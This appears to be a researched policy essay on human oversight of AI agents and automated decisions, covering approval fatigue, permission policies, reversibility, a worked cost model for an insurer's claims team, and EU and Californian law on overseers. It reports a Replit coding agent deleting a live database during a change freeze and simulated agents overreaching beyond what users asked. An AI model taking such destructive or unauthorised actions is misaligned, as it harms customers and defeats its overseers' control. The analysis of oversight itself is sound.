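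In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Eduardo Salas, Shawn Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as intended, but the studies could not establish whether it made flying safer, which is hard to measure because accidents are so rare. At the insurer, a trained handler would say, "The agent has used the wrong date, so please hold this letter," rather than, "Does this look right to you?" The training would be wasted if only the handlers attended, because their managers decide whether speaking up has any effect.

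### Fewer approvals and reversible actions

An agent may take far more steps than anybody can check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both describe approval fatigue as a core weakness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) likewise argues that, because attention is limited, asking a reviewer who is getting tired about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. A reviewer approving all 1,000 might recognise 20% of the harmful ones, or 4. If she sees only 200 actions, including 15 of the harmful ones, and recognises 60% of those, she stops 9.

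Someone still has to decide which 200 she sees. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for that paper, they agreed only moderately about which were risky (Fleiss' kappa = 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the risk may also not be visible in the action alone. A $9,000 payment looks routine unless the handler knows that the agent paid the same customer $9,000 yesterday.

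Asking people for fewer approvals can also weaken oversight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided on each action individually, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual decisions and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer.

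People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through themselves. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear, and nobody in a simulation loses money by approving carelessly. Still, the result suggests the insurer shouldn't count on handlers to be more careful just because it asks them less often. It could forbid the agent to make the most serious decisions, because a handler who must settle a large claim herself has to read the file, while one who is asked to confirm a refusal can approve it without reading.

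People are more likely to click through prompts that tell them little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure. The paper recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone.

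Making actions reversible protects people even when nobody is paying attention. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. In early 2025, after its lawyers had filed court papers citing cases invented by an AI tool, the American law firm Morgan & Morgan instead added a box to its AI platform that lawyers must tick to acknowledge the tool's limits. People can get used to ticking such a box without reading it, so it protects less against a careless moment than Replit's change does.

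The insurer could hold every refusal letter for a day to give handlers time to withdraw it. The delay would not help a customer whose flooded floor needs drying tonight, so urgent claims would need a faster route to a person.

### What a combination would cost the claims team

Suppose the insurer has ten handlers, each working 150 hours a month, and an agent that decides roughly 8,000 claims. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has tested this combination.

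| Monthly activity | Handlers' hours | Specialists' and engineer's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each handler assesses 8 random claims before seeing the agent's decision (45 minutes each) | 60 | 0 |
| A specialist settles the 8 claims on which they disagree (45 minutes each) | 0 | 6 |
| Handlers decide the 80 large claims that the agent would have refused (45 minutes each) | 60 | 0 |
| Handlers check 180 routine decisions, 30 with planted errors (10 minutes each), which a specialist prepares | 30 | 10 |
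| A handler and a specialist deal with 40 pauses (30 minutes each) | 20 | 20 |
| All ten handlers, a specialist and the engineer meet for an hour to discuss the agent's instructions | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 180 | 38 |

The plan takes 12% of the handlers' time. If handlers cost $30 an hour and the others $60, the monthly bill is

180 × $30 + 38 × $60 = $7,680

An insurer would have to prevent 16 wrong decisions a month to cover this if each one costs it $500, or 154 if each costs $50.

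Reading files alone would not achieve either figure. The handlers would read 310 real claims, not counting the planted errors. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, those claims contain about 15 or 16 errors, so at $500 per error, even reviewers who caught them all would barely cover the cost. The plan pays off comfortably only if a handler's discovery leads the engineer to correct the instructions, because one misread clause may affect dozens of claims that nobody opens. The pauses and the monthly meeting, which take up few of the hours, are therefore worth more than their share of the time suggests.

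As the agent improves, the insurer could reasonably check fewer routine decisions. It should be slower to cut the 80 blind assessments, which keep the handlers in practice and independently estimate the agent's error rate. One month's sample would contain only about four errors, too few to show a trend, but a year's would contain about 48. Without the blind assessments, the insurer could mistake a fall in complaints for an improvement in the agent.

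## Legal rights and collective bargaining over machine decisions

An employer that gives employees time to check an agent's decisions can take that time away when money is short. A law or union agreement makes that harder. But most law on machine decisions protects the person the decision affects. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if a bank's software refuses a loan with no human involvement, the applicant can usually insist that a person review the case and can contest the result. The article gives no rights to the bank employee who reviews the case. Unless another law helps her, her employer decides how much time, information and power she has.

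### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act does more for overseers, mainly through *Article 14* and *Article 26*. *Article 14* requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reverse its decisions and stop it safely. *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

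On paper, these duties help people notice and override errors. They do less to help people question decisions, because neither article protects an overseer whose manager punishes her for an override. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that operators may let a decision stand because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. The EDPS advises, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), that operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions, but this advice is not binding. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but this may not help a handler who reverses a wrong refusal, because she has not reported a breach.

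Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own resources, so "necessary support" could mean an hour per file or much less. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) criticises both laws for saying too little about the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in an organisation's governance.

Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so many overseers will get nothing from them. The Act's list of these systems includes software used to assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, so it would cover loan decisions like those the bankers had to explain. For insurance, it lists only risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. If the fictitious insurer were in the EU, an agent that settled claims for burst pipes would probably not be on the list. Software that evaluated the handlers' performance would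 be, and the insurer would have to tell them before using it. The handlers would therefore have a clearer right to be told about the software that rates them than about the agent whose mistakes they are supposed to catch.

Even the covered employees must wait longer for these rules to apply. The rules were due to cover high-risk uses in fields such as employment and essential services from 2 August 2026, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the new date as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and late national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also relaxes a general training duty. Employers previously had to ensure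 that staff who used AI understood it well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

### Protection for the person who overrides

The EU has gone further for people who find work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions about workers. Under Article 10, these overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and they "enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing their job.

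If a delivery platform's software flags a courier for fraud because his phone showed him in the wrong street, only a human may decide to suspend his account. Article 11 entitles the courier to an explanation, a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision, and a written reply within two weeks if he asks for a review. The platform may not punish the reviewer for finding in his favour. When the decision has infringed his rights, the platform must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software, so a review can protect other couriers too.

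A reviewer's protection for overriding decisions may still be hard to use. If a courier presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform must generally prove that it had another reason. The directive applies this rule to people who work through the platform and does not mention the office staff who review decisions about them. A reviewer with a poor rating might therefore have to prove that her overrides caused it. The directive also covers only decisions about platform workers, so it would not help an insurance handler who reverses a decision about a customer.

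EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for adopting the whistleblower rules late.

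Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine of that size gives a platform good reason to put a person in charge of dismissals, but not necessarily to give that person enough time to review each case.

### Who must decide in California

California instead reserves one kind of decision for people. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Signing a batch of refusals without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, would not meet this standard.

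The law gives the clinician formal authority and requires her to look at the evidence, but it does not set a minimum time for each case or forbid an employer to rank clinicians by speed. It also does not directly address targets for staff who only make recommendations, such as naviHealth's case managers. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts, but a clinician would have to show that a rushed review was illegal.

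Proposals on algorithmic management mostly concern workers as the people affected by machine decisions. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required a person to review decisions to discipline or dismiss a worker when the employer had relied mainly on software. Newsom objected that it imposed broad notice requirements on businesses, even for harmless tools.

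The state's privacy agency has adopted rules that firms must follow from 1 January 2027 when software makes important decisions about people, including hiring and dismissal. The rules count a human reviewer as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A firm whose reviewers meet this test avoids several duties to the people affected, which gives it a reason to let reviewers make real decisions, but also a reason to overstate how well they meet the test.

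The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management in ordinary employment. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) reported on 30 November that the responsible commissioner hoped to adopt it in early December. Adoption by the Commission would only produce a proposal for the European Parliament and national governments to negotiate. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to include independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy.

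| Law | Decisions it covers | What the overseer gets | Protection written for overseers who override | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses, such as credit and hiring | Training, authority, support and a system she can override | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through platforms | Training and authority to override | Yes | Four countries met the deadline |
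| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | The decision itself | No | In force |

### Bargaining before the system arrives

Employees who know the work can bargain over review time, which legislators cannot set correctly for every job. German law gives employees an unusually strong position. In a workplace with at least five permanent staff, they can elect a works council, and under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

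A German works council's right to agree to or refuse employee monitoring would often cover an AI agent's log. At the insurer, the log might show which handler reversed each of the agent's refusals and how long she took. The council could withhold agreement until managers promised not to use individual reversal rates in appraisals, which would remove one of the main reasons for handlers to stay silent. The council could not use this right to decide how the agent should interpret a "sudden" leak, because the right covers monitoring of employees rather than decisions about customers.

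A works council can also lose its right to negotiate when the employer has no access to the data. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found no monitoring to negotiate over because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts.

A works council also needs to understand the systems it is negotiating over. Since 2021, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays. The two sides must still agree on the expert and the cost. The Platform Work Directive gives platform workers' representatives a similar right, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Without such rights, consultation may achieve little. According to the IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement,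 roughly half of employees saw consultative committees mainly as a way for managers to pass information down.

Some unions have bargained over the power to disagree with a machine. The California Nurses Association has contracts with hospitals under which new technology must not limit nurses' independent professional judgement. Such a clause would have given Adam Hart, the emergency nurse in Nevada, a contractual reason to refuse the sepsis protocol. But a union usually enforces a contract through a grievance that takes weeks, and his patient needed a decision in minutes. The clause would probably help most if supervisors knew about it beforehand and expected the union to enforce it.

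### Does worker voice hold technology back?

In *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries to examine whether giving workers a say slows the adoption of technology, as employers often worry it will. Workplaces with a works council or similar body were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software than otherwise similar workplaces without one. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may be more likely to have both such a body and these technologies.

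*Contested Transparency* (2023), by Burdin, Landini, Belloc and Stefano Dughera, uses a stronger method. It compares workplaces just above and just below the size at which employees in many countries gain the right to a representative body. These workplaces should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from representation. The researchers found that representation increased the use of digital monitoring. They suggest that workers resist monitoring less when they can prevent its misuse, which makes the technology more useful to the employer.

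These results are evidence against the idea that representation generally blocks technology, but they do not show that it improves oversight. A works council may accept a monitoring system in return for better pay, and the surveys did not cover whether anybody could override a machine's decision. The data also predate firms' use of AI agents. Aloisi and De Stefano mention an encouraging but very small OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from technology.

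### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, thinks many oversight rules do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be allowed to depart from the software's advice, and some require meaningful human involvement, for example by mandating explanations or training.

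Green argues that none of these solves the problem. A firm can satisfy the first by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. The second depends on people knowing when to depart from the machine's advice, but research often finds that they override it badly. The third relies on remedies that have not reliably enabled people to catch errors. He concludes that people generally cannot do what the policies require of them. A government can then justify adopting a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it, and blame that person when the system fails.

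He would require a public agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all before using it, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the insurer had to provide the same kind of justification, it would need to test whether its handlers could catch the agent's errors before it let the agent refuse any claims.

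The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) shares some of Green's concerns. It warns against using a human to deflect accountability, and suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were fully automated. One reply to Green is that people are better at some kinds of oversight than others. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, for example, noticed many scores that were too low. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. Much of the discouraging evidence concerns the last of these, and a law could reasonably require less.

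Human involvement may also matter for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, a paper on Article 14, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked meaningful human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions. A customer who can explain her flooded kitchen to someone who can approve payment may reasonably think the process fairer, even if the agent would have been just as accurate.

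Prior approval can fail as well. Australia's Cabinet approved the package containing Robodebt after receiving a proposal that did not mention income averaging. An agent can also change after approval, when the vendor updates the model or an engineer edits the instructions. Someone still has to notice errors while the system is running.

Green can accept much of this, because he does not object to oversight that is backed by evidence. The remaining dispute is over what an organisation may do before it has that evidence. His answer seems right for a benefits agency, whose mistakes could leave people without food and with nowhere else to go. For small insurance claims that can be corrected later, a limited trial with careful rechecking may be the only way to get the evidence. A works council with a veto and its own expert could demand such a trial, though it would represent staff rather than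 customers.

### What employers say about cost and delay

Employers object that these rights cost money even when nobody uses them. Staff need training, firms must keep logs, and negotiation can delay a system that would have saved money. Suppose an agent would save the insurer $60,000 a month, and bargaining over it takes four months. Suppose also that the agreement lets handlers stop 40 more wrong decisions a month that would each have cost the insurer $500.

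Cost of the delay: 4 × $60,000 = $240,000

Monthly benefit: 40 × $500 = $20,000

The agreement would save enough in a year to cover the cost of the delay. If each error cost the insurer only $50, this would take ten years, and the system might be obsolete by then. The insurer's complaint would then be reasonable from its own point of view, though perhaps not from its customers'.

Small firms have a stronger case, because an expert or a legal review costs them as much as it costs a large firm. The directive partly addresses this by requiring only firms with more than 250 workers to pay for experts. The AI Act's postponement is less targeted, since it relieves large firms that could afford to comply as well as small ones that could not. It also gives employers more time to install systems before they must show that anyone can oversee them.

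### How to tell whether a right changes practice

A signed policy is weak evidence that employees can exercise a right in practice. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight is effective, while testing real overseers in their workplaces takes a lot of time and money. An inspector could confirm in minutes that an insurer has a procedure for reversing an AI agent's refusals. To learn whether the procedure works, she would have to plant errors, see who catches them, and find out what happened to employees who had disagreed with the agent.

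Practice can lag far behind the law, as in Spain, where the Riders' Law was meant to make delivery couriers employees. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* describes a company that responded with cosmetic changes. After a year, the authorities had enforced no penalties against it, although workers, unions, inspectors and even middle managers knew about the problems.

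Some countries adopted the Platform Work Directive on time and others were late, so researchers could measure its effect by rechecking random samples of account suspensions in both groups. Suppose reviewers in both groups had previously reversed 40% of wrongful suspensions, and a year later they reverse 60% in the countries with the new law and 45% in the others. The estimated effect of the law would then be 15 percentage points.

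Estimated effect of the law: (60 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 15 percentage points

Large platforms may change their systems throughout the EU at once, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. The researchers would also need to check whether reviewers had begun to reverse more justified suspensions as well as unjustified ones.

Researchers could test whether California's SB 1120 changed practice by comparing state-regulated health plans with plans that employers fund themselves. State insurance law generally does not cover self-funded plans, though the same insurers often administer them. If the law changed practice, clinicians should have begun spending longer on refusals under state-regulated plans than under self-funded ones, and a recheck of random files should find fewer mistakes in the state-regulated plans. If an insurer used one process for both, this comparison could not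 reveal the law's effect, and researchers would have to compare the insurer's records from before and after January 2025.
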